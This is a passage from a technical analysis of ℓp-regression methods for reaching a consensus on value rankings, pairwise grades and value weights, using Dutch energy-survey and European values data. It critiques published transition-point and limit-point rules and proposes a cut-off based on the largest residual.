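This approach, called extended goal programming, minimises total disagreement at λ = 1 and the largest disagreement at λ = 0. The problem is linear for every λ, so the analyst can add any linear constraint and still use a standard solver.

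With coefficient λ, the council accepts up to (1 − λ)/λ units of extra total disagreement to reduce the largest residual by one unit. At λ = 0.4 that limit is 1.5. For the five residents, moving the consensus from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.1 to the total and takes 0.1 off the largest residual, so the council accepts 1 unit of extra disagreement per unit of reduction. Moving it on to 0.5 adds another 0.6 to the total and takes off another 0.2, which is 3 units per unit of reduction and exceeds the limit.

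| λ | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Below 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The consensus jumps from one number to the next as λ falls. It can take a value in between only when λ is exactly 0.5 or 0.25, where every answer in a range is equally good. As p varies, the consensus instead moves smoothly through 0.32, 0.418 and 0.456.

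These jumps make the mixture a poor choice for the Dutch judgements. If the analyst solves all 30 entries together with equal influence weights, every entry of the consensus is 0 when λ is above about 0.00005 and 0.5 when λ is below that. So almost every λ gives one of the two tables that could not help the council choose between its options.

The tiny threshold also shows that λ depends on the number of people. Every added resident increases the total, but may not increase the largest residual. If 100 people gave each of the five answers, the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25 would fall to about 0.01 and 0.003, and λ = 0.4 would give 0.2 instead of 0.3. Using the average residual instead of the total removes this dependence. The consensus for a given p doesn't have this dependence, because copying everybody the same number of times leaves the balance condition unchanged.

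The two parameters also weight people in the middle differently. With p, somebody twice as far from the consensus pulls 2ᵖ⁻¹ times as hard, or four times at p = 3, regardless of how far away others are. With λ, only the largest residual gets extra weight, so a resident almost as far away as the most distant one counts no more than a resident close to the consensus. An intermediate p is the better choice if the council wants to protect a sizeable minority whose members disagree to different degrees. The mixture is more useful when the council wants to state how much extra total distance it would accept to protect the most distant resident, or when the consensus must use whole-number ranks, because mixed-integer linear solvers handle that problem routinely.

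## Recovering a valid ranking and valid value weights

Solving the regression gives one number for each entry, but the objective does not ensure that these numbers together form a valid ranking or valid value weights. The consensus may place a value at position 2.5, contain a cycle of preferences among three values, or have weights that sum to 105%. Lera-Leri and colleagues add no constraints to prevent this, so an analyst who needs a valid ranking or valid weights has to process the result further, and how much work this takes depends on the encoding.

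### Rank positions

A position of 2.5 places a value between second and third. To get a ranking, the analyst sorts the positions and decides which differences are small enough to treat as ties. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat positions within 0.05 of each other as tied, and under this rule at least three of the five Dutch values tie at every p they report.

The rule does not always produce a valid ranking. If three values have positions 2.90, 2.94 and 2.98, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first ranks above the third. None of the published Dutch rankings has this problem, although extrapolating from the positions at p = 10 suggests that it would appear between about p = 30 and p = 45. The analyst can avoid it by sorting the positions and starting a new group only where two neighbours are more than 0.05 apart, which puts all three values in one group.

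A fixed threshold also creates more ties as p rises. When every value is ranked first by somebody and last by somebody else, all the positions move towards the middle, so the gaps shrink even if the order stays the same. A threshold based on sampling error would be easier to defend at p = 2. With 795 residents whose answers spread evenly over five places, the standard error of an average position is about 0.05, so gaps somewhat larger than 0.05 could arise by chance.

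Some decisions need a strict ranking, with exactly one value in each place. For any finite p, finding the closest one is an assignment problem, the same kind of problem as giving each of several workers one job at the lowest total cost. Putting value j in position k adds a fixed penalty to the sum of powers, whatever happens to the other values:

c[j, k] = Σᵢ wᵢ · |Rᵢ[j] − k|ᵖ,

where Rᵢ[j] is the position that stakeholder i gave to value j. The analyst chooses one position for each value so that the penalties add up to as little as possible.

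Suppose eleven residents rank three values:

- three choose cooperation, then landscape, then self-determination;
- three choose cooperation, then self-determination, then landscape;
- five choose landscape, then self-determination, then cooperation.

With equal influence weights, the penalties at p = 1 are:

| Value | In first place | In second place | In third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 10 | 11 | **12** |
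| Landscape | **9** | 8 | 13 |
| Self-determination | 14 | **3** | 8 |

Cooperation has a penalty of 10 in first place because five residents ranked it third, two places away. The ranking with the lowest total penalty, in bold, is landscape, self-determination, cooperation, at 24. The best ranking with cooperation first totals 26.

Six of the eleven residents rank cooperation first, so its median position is 1, yet the closest strict ranking puts it last. Opinion on cooperation is so divided that its penalty hardly depends on its position, and the other two values determine the ranking. A council that chose p = 1 to follow the majority would probably do better to publish the medians, with cooperation first and the other two tied.

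At p = 2, sorting the values by mean position always gives the closest strict ranking, because the penalty for placing a value at rank k is the total influence weight times the squared distance between k and the value's mean position, plus a constant. Here the means are 1.82 for landscape, 1.91 for cooperation and 2.27 for self-determination, and solving the assignment problem gives the same order.

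The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of values. With five values, the analyst can check all 120 rankings. At p = ∞, the analyst minimises the largest residual instead of a sum, and several rankings often tie. If each value is somebody's last choice, every ranking puts first a value that somebody put last, which gives the largest possible residual. In the example above, all six rankings tie with a largest residual of 2.

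### Pairwise grades

Positions can always be sorted into a ranking, but consensus grades for pairs can form a cycle. Suppose three residents hold the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, and grade each comparison 1 if they prefer the first option and 0 if they prefer the second. Two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The median grade for each of these comparisons is 1, so the consensus at p = 1 totally prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

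Raising p weakens this cycle but does not break it. All three grades are 0.67 at p = 2 and 0.59 at p = 3, and they reach 0.5 (indifference) only at p = ∞. With rank positions, the same three people would produce a three-way tie, since each value comes first, second and third once. The European data cannot contain a cycle because they have only two values.

Transitivity constraints rule cycles out. If each consensus grade must be 0 or 1, and the two grades for a pair must add up to 1, the analyst requires for every three values that

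x[a, b] + x[b, c] + x[c, a] ≤ 2.

A cycle would make the left side 3. The grades must be whole numbers, because three grades of 2/3 add up to 2 and would satisfy the inequality while still forming a cycle. With yes/no comparisons and p = 1, this is the Kemeny problem, which Abia Alonso and colleagues cite as a classic case of distance-based aggregation. It becomes computationally hard as the number of values grows. Because every residual is 0 or 1 with yes/no comparisons, raising it to a higher power changes nothing, and the same rankings are closest for every finite p. In the three-person example, the residents' own orders tie for closest, and the council still has to pick one.

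For graded answers the analyst can require preferences to add up along a chain:

x[a, c] − 0.5 = (x[a, b] − 0.5) + (x[b, c] − 0.5).

This amounts to giving each value a score and making each grade 0.5 plus the difference between the scores of the two values compared. Solving for the scores is another ℓp-regression, with two non-zero entries in each row of A, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. The condition suits mild preferences better than strong ones. A resident who grades a over b and b over c at 0.9 would have to grade a over c at 1.3, which is off the scale. Even if every resident gave 0.9 for all three comparisons, the consensus could not reproduce their answers.

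Lera-Leri and colleagues treat the consensus grades for j over k and k over j as separate unknowns, yet in their European results the two still add up to 1 at every p. This is because each country's own two grades add up to 1. Each country's grade for k over j is therefore 1 minus its grade for j over k, and the same relation holds between the two minimisers, provided that each is unique.

At p = 1, the consensus may not be unique. Any grade from 0.48 to 0.51 for religiosity over permissiveness ties for the minimum distance, as does any grade from 0.49 to 0.52 for the reverse. A solver could therefore have returned two grades that add up to as little as 0.97 or as much as 1.03, instead of exactly 1. With three or more values, the same can happen at p = ∞ for any pair less disputed than the most disputed one.

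Missing answers can break the symmetry at any p. Suppose three residents grade a over b at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first doesn't grade b over a. At p = 2 the two consensus grades are 0.6 and 0.55, which do not sum to 1. The simplest safeguard is to fill in each missing answer as 1 minus the resident's reverse answer, solve for one consensus grade per pair, and set the other to 1 minus that grade.

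### Value weights

Value weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose three residents divide importance among three values as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). Each value receives weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, one from each resident. The medians are all 0.3 and add up to 0.9, while the midranges are all 0.35 and add up to 1.05. The means are all 1/3 and add up to 1.

Only the mean has this property for all data, as Abia Alonso (2025) proves. The mean has it because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums. Other choices of p also have it in some special cases. If there are only two values, each person's second weight is 1 minus the first, so the mirror-image argument applies again. If there are only two people and they have equal influence, the consensus on each value is the midpoint of their answers for every p above 1.

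Even at p = 2, the property depends on each person having the same influence on every value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses squared distances but divides each residual by 1 minus the person's own weight on that value, so people resist changes most on the values they care about most. Applying this formula to the three residents entry by entry would give each value a weight of 0.47, or 1.41 in total. The paper's algorithm avoids this by replacing the weights at each step with the nearest valid ones.

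An analyst can repair invalid weights by dividing them by their total, or prevent them by adding the sum-to-one constraint to the minimisation. In the symmetrical example both can give a third each. They differ for three residents with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6):

| p | Unconstrained consensus | After rescaling | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | Many solutions |
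| 2 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |
| ∞ | 0.50, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.43, 0.33, 0.23 |

At p = ∞, rescaling leaves a largest residual of 0.40, and the constraint reduces it to 0.37. Rescaling lowers the largest weight the most, which moves it furthest from the weight its strongest supporter gave it. With the constraint, each value is the same distance below the highest weight that anyone gave it. The constraint is therefore the better choice if the council wants the closest valid weights. The advantage of rescaling is that it preserves the ratios between the weights, so it ranks options in the same order as the unconstrained weights do.

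At p = 1, the rescaled weights give a total disagreement of 2.2, the lowest possible for valid weights. The second and third residents' own weights also give 2.2, as does (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), so any of the three values could come first. Raising a weight above its median moves it closer to one resident and further from two, so the total grows by the same amount whichever value gets the missing importance. With the constraint, an odd number of equally influential people no longer guarantees a unique answer at p = 1.

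Rescaling fails altogether in Abia Alonso's commuting example because each person gives all the importance to a different value, so the medians are all 0. Abia Alonso reports only the equal split, but at p = 1 every valid set of weights has a total disagreement of 4, including one that gives everything to a single value. Abia Alonso allows for ties at p = 1 but expects the tied solutions to be close together, which they are not here.

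The non-negativity condition also matters. Suppose three people each give 0.95 to a different value and 0.05 to the same fourth value. At p = ∞, with only the sum-to-one equation, the fourth value gets −0.425. Adding non-negativity raises it to 0 and gives the other three a third each. Everyone agreed on 0.05 for the fourth value, and the mean would have kept it, but the minimisation gives 0 because this reduces the largest residual from 0.633 to 0.617.

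At p = 2 the analyst needs no solver for these constraints. Linear programming handles them at p = 1 and p = ∞, and the nested bisections or a conic solver handles them at other values of p. Abia Alonso used the general minimisation function in SciPy, a Python library, and named BFGS as the algorithm. SciPy's BFGS doesn't handle constraints, but by default the function uses SLSQP instead when given any. The resulting weights jump between p = 400 and p = 500 because of underflow.

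Turning weights into a ranking raises the question of ties again. For 36 European countries at p = 1, the thesis reports weights of 0.2600 for religiosity, 0.2598 for conservatism, 0.2400 for liberalism and 0.2399 for permissiveness, and prints them as a strict order. Elsewhere, the thesis counts a difference between two methods' weights as significant only if it is at least a fifth of an even share, which is 0.05 for four values. By that standard, all four values tie. At p = ∞, religiosity (0.285) ranks above permissiveness (0.215) by the same standard, but both tie with liberalism (0.237), so these weights would also need grouping by gaps.

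### When preferences and interpretations do not match

A valid ranking can still mislead because the method aggregates preferences and interpretations separately. Abia Alonso and colleagues illustrate this with an example about guns, in which people interpret security in opposite ways.

Suppose everyone in a town gives security a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3. A proposal would let residents carry guns. Half the town judges it at 1 under security and half at −1, and everyone judges it at 0.1 under cost. If each resident multiplies their judgements by the weights and adds the results, half score the proposal at 0.73 and the other half at −0.67. The consensus weights are also 0.7 and 0.3. But for every p above 1, the consensus judgement under security is 0, a view that no resident holds. The proposal therefore scores 0.03 and narrowly passes because of cost, the value that everyone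 considered less important.

Choosing p = 1 does not remove the mismatch when opinion is uneven. Suppose that out of ten residents:

- four rank security first and think guns promote it;
- three rank security first and think guns demote it;
- three rank security last and think guns promote it.

Seven of the ten residents rank security first, and seven think guns promote it, so the consensus adopts both positions, although only four residents hold both. The three who favour gun control also rank security first, so they helped give it the high rank that now counts in favour of guns.

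A person ranks a value highly because of what they take it to mean, and Abia Alonso argues that preferences over clashing meanings cannot guide a decision. A council could check for such clashes before it aggregates preferences, with what Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call coherence. Coherence is the share of comparisons on which a proposed common interpretation agrees with a person's own, averaged over everyone. In the town divided evenly over whether carrying guns serves security better than banning them, either answer has a coherence of only 0.5.

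One remedy that Abia Alonso and colleagues propose is to split the disputed value into "personal security" and "public security". In the divided town, half the residents would then give 0.7 to personal security and half would give 0.7 to public security. At p = 2, each value would get a consensus weight of 0.35. If the proposal scores 1 under personal security and −1 under public security, its total is still 0.03. Splitting the value doesn't settle the dispute, but the council can now see that the proposal has opposite scores under two equally weighted values. Before the split, it saw one top value that appeared neutral. The drawback is that somebody has to notice the ambiguity before collecting the weights.

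Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues form groups instead. Each person has one tolerance for differences in judgements and another for differences in weights, and two people stay linked only while their differences are within both tolerances. Residents who share a ranking but disagree about guns can therefore end up in different groups. With the median distance between pairs as the tolerance, the method finds eight groups among 876 Dutch participants and two among the European countries. A council would then have several value systems to reconcile instead of the single one it wanted, though this may be a more honest result.

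Abia Alonso suggests that comparing people's scores for actions could also work when their interpretations differ. Each person's score would combine their own weights with their own judgements. This is straightforward if the council only needs consensus scores. If it also wants the weights and judgements behind them, the problem multiplies unknown weights by unknown judgements and is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is not the best.

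## Finding the p beyond which egalitarian gains are small

Raising p from 2 to 3 can change which value ranks first, while raising it from 200 to 300 changes almost nothing. A council that wants to compare several consensuses therefore needs to know roughly where the differences stop mattering. Lera-Leri and colleagues propose two values of p for this, the transition point and the limit point. The transition point is a useful rough guide, but the limit point is less reliable because the 2024 rule for finding it depends heavily on how many numbers the analyst adds up. Comparing the largest residual with the smallest value it could take gives a better cut-off.

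### The two landmarks

Write x(p) for the consensus at a given p. The transition point is the p at which

‖x(1) − x(p)‖ₚ = ‖x(p) − x(∞)‖ₚ,

so the consensus there is equally far from the utilitarian and the egalitarian ends. Smaller values of p form the utilitarian zone and larger values form the egalitarian zone.

The limit point is the p beyond which the consensus is approximately the same as at p = ∞. In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues tested for it by comparing the distance still to go with the whole distance between the two ends:

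‖x(p) − x(∞)‖ₚ / ‖x(1) − x(∞)‖₁ < ε.

In 2024 Lera-Leri and colleagues instead looked at how much the minimised objective falls when p rises by one:

(U_{p−1} − U_p) / U_p < ε.

Both papers describe ε only as small. The calculations below assume 0.05.

The 2024 paper reports these values:

| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | near 3 | 13 |
| Dutch judgements | near 3 | 15 |
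| European grades, population weights | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements, population weights | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The researchers conclude that both landmarks depend on the data, so a decision-maker has to find them again for each new problem. They also recommend comparing the transition points for preferences and interpretations. A p below both transition points gives a utilitarian consensus for the whole value system, a p above both gives an egalitarian one, and a p between them gives a mixed one. A council can avoid a mixed result by using one p for preferences and another for interpretations.

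### One transition point for entries that move differently

The Dutch consensus rankings show how much a single transition point can hide. Each number is a position, with 1 as the top:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
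| 4 | 2.42 | 2.73 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 2.81 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 7 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With a tie threshold of 0.05, the order changes only twice. Cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first at p = 1, cost-effectiveness leads alone from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at p = ∞.

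Nature and landscape is halfway from 2.00 to 3.00 before p = 2, while cost-effectiveness reaches its halfway point only shortly before p = 5. The reported transition point near 3 is a compromise between them. Leadership has the same position at both ends of the range of p and dips in between. Its position is therefore equally far from both end positions at every p, so leadership alone has no meaningful transition point.

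A consensus can also be halfway by this distance but less than halfway to an egalitarian result. The largest residual in the rankings, which belongs to residents who put cost-effectiveness last, falls from 3.00 at p = 1 to 2.00 at p = ∞. At p = 3 it is still 2.69, so less than a third of the reduction has happened.

The European grade for religiosity raises two further problems. With equal influence weights, the transition point depends on which of the tied p = 1 solutions the solver returns. It is a little below 2 if the solver returns 0.48, which makes the halfway grade 0.53, and a little below 3 if the solver returns 0.51. With population weights, the consensus grade is 0.495 at p = 2 and 0.521 at p = 3, so religiosity overtakes permissiveness in between. The grade is 0.512 at the transition point, so religiosity already ranks first while p is still in the utilitarian zone. The p at which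 the order of two values changes probably matters more to a council than the p at which the distances are equal.

### How fast one entry moves

When a share q of equally influential stakeholders answer 1 and the rest answer 0, the formula already used for the Dutch judgements, x / (1 − x) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/(p − 1)), shows how fast the consensus x moves. With one stakeholder in ten answering 1, it gives:

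| p | Consensus | Largest residual | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The transition point is exactly 3, because 0.25 is halfway between 0 and 0.5. For any other minority share q, the transition point is 1 + ln((1 − q)/q) / ln 3. For the published Dutch shares, this formula gives 1.2 for leadership when the municipality leads, which 45.2% of residents recorded, and about 6 for leadership when the municipality becomes a major energy supplier, which only about 0.4% recorded. At p = 3, some of the 30 judgements are almost at their egalitarian value and others have barely moved towards theirs.

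The formula also shows how the consensus approaches the midpoint. Let L = ln((1 − q)/q). Then x = 1 / (1 + e^(L/(p − 1))). When p is large, the exponent is small, and 1 / (1 + eᶻ) is close to 1/2 − z/4 for small z. The gap to the midpoint is therefore about

L / (4(p − 1)).

For q = 0.1 and p = 10 this gives 0.061, which agrees with the table. Halving the gap requires roughly doubling p. The early increases in p bring most of the change, and the remaining gap shrinks slowly, most slowly where the minority is smallest.

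Rankings behave similarly at large p, because residents at the two outermost positions exert almost all the pull. At p = 10, the consensus position of cost-effectiveness is 2.74, which is 1.74 places from first and 2.26 places from last. For the pulls to balance, the residents who put it first must outnumber those who put it last by about (2.26/1.74)⁹, or 10.5 to 1. With this ratio, its consensus position is 2.80 at p = 13, the published limit point, and does not come within 0.05 of the other values until p is just below 50. So at p = 13, where the 2024 paper treats the two rankings as practically equal, the values are still far from the full tie at p = ∞.

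### The 2022 test mixes two norms

The 2022 test is sensibly based on how much of the distance between the ends remains, but it measures the remaining distance with the p-norm and the whole distance with the 1-norm. The 1-norm adds the gaps on all the entries, whereas the p-norm for large p is close to the largest single gap. The test therefore becomes easier to pass as the number of entries grows.

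Each of the 30 Dutch judgements moves from 0 to 0.5, so the denominator is 15. The published shares give a numerator of about 0.59 at p = 4. The ratio is 0.04, which passes at a tolerance of 0.05. But at p = 4 the consensus on leadership for the major-supplier option is about 0.14, so the few residents who recorded that link have a residual of 0.86, 73% more than the unavoidable 0.5.

Even a consensus that had not moved would pass this test by p = 9, because 30^(1/9) · 0.5 / 15 is 0.049. Using the same norm in the numerator and denominator would correct the problem. The largest gap is the natural choice, since one slow entry would keep it large even if the other 29 were fast.

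A smaller problem is that the ratio is undefined when the two ends coincide, as they do for symmetrical answers, because its denominator is then 0. The ratio can also change when several consensuses tie at p = 1, since the denominator depends on which one the solver returns.

### The 2024 test depends on the size of the data

The 2024 test is easier to apply because the analyst needs only the objective at two neighbouring values of p, not the consensus at p = 1 or p = ∞. But the objective falls as p rises even when the consensus doesn't change.

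Suppose that all M residuals equal r and every influence weight is 1. Then

U_p = (M · rᵖ)^(1/p) = M^(1/p) · r,

and the relative fall from p − 1 to p is

M^(1/(p − 1)) / M^(1/p) − 1 = M^(1/(p(p − 1))) − 1.

The residual r cancels out, so the limit point the test gives depends only on M and the tolerance, not on the size of the residuals.

In general, M stands for the total influence weight over all residuals. For the Dutch data it is the number of residuals, 3,975 for rankings and 23,850 for judgements. The European population weights add up to 1, so M is just the number of entries, two for the grades and four for the judgements. With a tolerance of 0.05, the formula comes close to all four published limit points:

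| Data | M | Limit point if all residuals were equal | Published limit point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | 3,975 | 14 | 13 |
| Dutch judgements | 23,850 | 15 | 15 |
| European grades | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| European judgements | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The formula does not use people's answers, yet its result is never more than one away from the p that the rule gives. The rule may therefore largely measure the size of the data.

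The small differences have plausible explanations. In the rankings, many residuals are well below the largest and hardly count at large p. If between about 630 and 2,000 of the 3,975 residuals dominated the sum, the rule would give 13. For the Dutch judgements, the fall calculated directly from the published shares is 5.2% at p = 14 and 4.5% at p = 15, which reproduces the published limit point. The European figures fit less well, because the published limit points are later than the formula predicts. When the weights add up to 1, unequal residuals can only make the fall smaller and the limit point earlier. The researchers probably used a tighter tolerance for these figures or scaled the objective differently.

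Multiplying every influence weight by the same number doesn't change the consensus, but it multiplies U_p by the p-th root of that number, which changes how fast U_p falls. If the analyst entered the 34 countries' populations as head-counts (about 687 million in total) instead of shares, M for the European grades would be about 1.4 billion, and the equal-residual limit point would be 22 instead of 5. For a single entry whose weights add up to 1, U_p never falls as p rises, so the test would pass at p = 2 for any data.

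These limit points depend on M only through its logarithm, so they stay fairly small even for very large surveys. The results therefore look reasonable, which may be why the dependence on size is easy to miss.

The size effect is simple to remove in principle. Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems*, study where to place facilities that nobody wants nearby, such as landfill sites. They note that the p-th root of a sum of p-th powers differs from the corresponding mean only by the factor n^(1/p), where n is the number of people. Dividing U_p by the corresponding factor would stop it from falling merely because the data are large, without changing which solution is best at a given p. But the result would still be a kind of average over all residuals, which can settle while one group's residual is still well above its minimum.

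The 2024 test also has a weakness that perfect scaling would not fix: it checks one step at a time, so it can miss a large change made up of many small steps. For the Dutch judgements, each step beyond the published limit point of p = 15 reduces U_p by less than 5%, but together these steps reduce it by nearly half, from about 0.93 to 0.5 at p = ∞. The largest residual at p = 15 is about 0.60, a fifth above the minimum.

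### A guarantee from the number of stakeholders

An analyst can find a safe value of p without seeing any answers. Take a single entry with N equally influential stakeholders, and let R* be the largest residual at the midrange, which is the smallest that any consensus can achieve. For the consensus at p,

largest residual at x(p) ≤ (sum of p-th powers at x(p))^(1/p)
≤ (sum of p-th powers at the midrange)^(1/p)
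≤ (N · R*ᵖ)^(1/p) = N^(1/p) · R*.

The first inequality holds because one term cannot exceed the whole sum. The second holds because x(p) minimises that sum. The third holds because no residual at the midrange exceeds R*. ∎

To guarantee that the largest residual is within 5% of the minimum, p must be at least ln N / ln 1.05, which is 73 for 34 countries and 137 for 795 residents. With unequal influence, N becomes the total weight divided by the smallest weight. Iceland has about 0.05% of the total population weight, so the p needed for the European countries rises to about 156.

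*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to welfare. It trains policies that affect N stakeholders and combines their rewards with a power mean, where p runs from 1 (utilitarian) down to −∞ (egalitarian). The search begins at p = −ln N / ln(1/α), because the policy that is best at that p achieves at least a share α of the best possible welfare for every more egalitarian p. For α = 0.95 and N = 34, this starting point is about −69.

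For a single entry the guarantee can be roughly halved. Suppose the largest residual, R, belongs to somebody above the consensus, and the lowest answer is r below it. At the consensus the upward and downward pulls are equal. The upward pull is at least Rᵖ⁻¹, and the downward pull is at most (N − 1) · rᵖ⁻¹, because at most N − 1 people are below and none is further away than r. Therefore

R / r ≤ (N − 1)^(1/(p − 1)).

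If the largest residual R is 5% above its minimum R*, then R/r = 1.05/0.95, because R + r = 2R*. The inequality therefore guarantees a largest residual within 5% of the minimum once p reaches 36 for 34 countries, or 68 for 795 residents. No better guarantee is possible from N alone, because the two sides of the inequality are equal when one dissenter answers 1 and everybody else answers 0.

Real data usually do better than this because several people tend to be near each extreme. At large p, the result depends on the ratio between the numbers of people at the two ends, not on the size of the whole group. For cost-effectiveness, where the ratio is about 10.5 to 1, the largest residual comes within 5% of its minimum at about p = 25. The European grades are more balanced. Georgia has the highest grade at 0.94 and Montenegro the next highest at 0.87, while Czechia, Denmark and Estonia lie between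 0.22 and 0.26. With equal influence weights, bisection on the published grades gives a consensus of 0.563 at p = 6. The largest residual is then Georgia's, at 0.377, which is 4.8% above the minimum of 0.36.

The Dutch judgements come closer to the worst case. For leadership on the major-supplier option, which only about three residents recorded, the largest residual does not fall within 5% of the minimum until p reaches 57.

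### A short list instead of a single cut-off

A council may not need to settle on one p if a few consensuses can represent the whole range. Gupta, Moondra and Singh call a set of solutions a portfolio if, for every p, at least one of them has an objective value within a chosen factor, 1 + ε, of the best possible (*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, 2025).

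Their algorithm starts with the best solution at p = 1. It then raises p until the best achievable objective has fallen by a factor of 1 + ε, adds the solution found there, and repeats until it reaches p = ∞. Each solution stays within a factor of 1 + ε of the best achievable objective for every p up to the next solution on the list, because raising p cannot increase a solution's objective and the best achievable objective has not yet fallen by more than that factor. With N costs to combine, the objective can fall by a factor of at most N over the whole range, so the list needs only about (ln N)/ε solutions.

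The bound is often loose. In the example where one stakeholder in ten answers 1, the consensuses at p = 1, p = 3 and p = 12 are enough to stay within 10% of the best objective at every p. The consensuses at p = 1 and p = ∞ alone would leave a shortfall of about 25% near p = 3.3. In later work, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compare their groups of like-minded people with the ℓp method only at these two values of p. For the Dutch judgements, the two consensuses are the table of zeros and the table of halves, so the comparison leaves out the values of p that a council would be most likely to use.

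Gupta and colleagues apply the idea to pharmacies in Mississippi. They choose locations for 10 new pharmacies in addition to 206 existing ones, and measure how far 16 groups of residents have to travel. Four plans illustrate the range:

| Reduction in average distance travelled | p = 1 | p = 5.4 | p = 13.5 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor rural residents, second district | 12% | 18% | 18% | 19% |
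| Poor rural residents, fourth district | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.63% |
| Better-off urban residents, third district | 10% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 11% |

Poor rural residents in the second district get almost all of their gain by p = 5.4. But the plans for p = 13.5 and p = ∞ still differ greatly for better-off urban residents in the third district. A council that had borrowed a limit point of 13 from the Dutch rankings would have considered those two plans practically the same.

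A pharmacy plan can change abruptly as p changes, because each pharmacy must be in one town or another. An unconstrained consensus moves smoothly with p, but decisions based on it can still jump, as they do when religiosity overtakes permissiveness. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. In a public health example, they summarise the whole range of p with three policies and show what each would mean for people of different ages and levels of education. Residents would probably find it easier to discuss three consensuses and their consequences than p itself.

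### Setting a cut-off

For the Dutch data, the possible rules give very different cut-offs. All except the published limit points use a tolerance of 5%:

| Rule | Rankings | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining distance, as defined in 2022 | about 25 | 4 |
| Fall in the objective, as published in 2024 | 13 | 15 |
| Largest residual close to its minimum on every entry | about 25 | 57 |
| Guarantee for any 795 answers | 68 | 68 |

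The largest residual is the best basis for a cut-off, because it is the quantity that the egalitarian principle is meant to reduce. Its ratio to the minimum doesn't depend on the units of the answers, and copying every stakeholder ten times or rescaling all the influence weights leaves it unchanged. An analyst can find the cut-off as follows:

1. For each entry, take half the distance between the lowest and highest answers. This is the smallest possible largest residual. Leave out any entry on which everyone agrees.
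2. Compute the consensus for a spread of values such as p = 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, treating preferences and interpretations separately.
3. At each p, divide the largest residual on each entry by its minimum and keep the highest of these ratios. Plot it against p, together with the mean residual.
4. Choose the smallest p from which the ratio stays within the stated tolerance, adding further values of p near that point if necessary.
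5. Mark every p at which two values change places or a different option comes out best.

The word "stays" in the fourth step matters because a residual can rise before it falls. In the Dutch rankings, the largest residual for leadership is at its minimum of 2.00 when p = 1, but rises to 2.10 when p = 2. An analyst who stopped at the first p within tolerance could stop too early.

The plot should include the mean residual because a small gain at large p may still be worth the accompanying rise in the mean. In the table for one stakeholder in ten, each 0.1 reduction in the largest residual raises the mean residual by 0.08, both between p = 2 and p = 3 and beyond p = 10. Both changes shrink at large p because the consensus moves less. With more varied answers, as a single entry moves further from the median towards the midrange, the same reduction in the largest residual can raise the mean by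 more than before, but never by less. The cut-off therefore marks where increasing p stops changing the consensus noticeably, but it doesn't show which of the remaining choices is best.

The tolerance is also a judgement, and it greatly affects the cut-off. Allowing 10% instead of 5% lowers the cut-off from about 25 to about 13 for the rankings, and from 57 to 29 for the judgements. In the rankings, 5% of the minimum is a tenth of a place and 10% is a fifth of a place. The researchers had to estimate each resident's ranking roughly, so a council could reasonably accept either tolerance, provided it chooses one before seeing which values rank highest.

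## Choosing p and checking the result

A council that has computed a consensus at several values of p still has to choose one, and the data do not determine that choice. Lera-Leri and colleagues offer guidelines in two stages. The decision-maker first checks which end of the range each consensus is closer to, separately for preferences and interpretations, and then looks at how the residuals change as p rises. Both stages help, but a consensus that passes them can still be empty or depend on a single person.

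### One p or two

The first stage compares two transition points, one for preferences and one for interpretations. At a transition point, the consensus is equally far from both ends of the range. A p between the two points is mixed, meaning it is utilitarian for one part of the value system and egalitarian for the other.

In the Dutch data, both transition points are near 3, so there is hardly any mixed zone. There, p = 2 is utilitarian for both parts and p = 5 is egalitarian for both. The European data with population weights have a mixed zone that includes p = 2.5.

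When the transition points are clearly different, the same p can represent quite different compromises in different parts. If the council wants the same leaning throughout, it is then reasonable to use a different p for each part.

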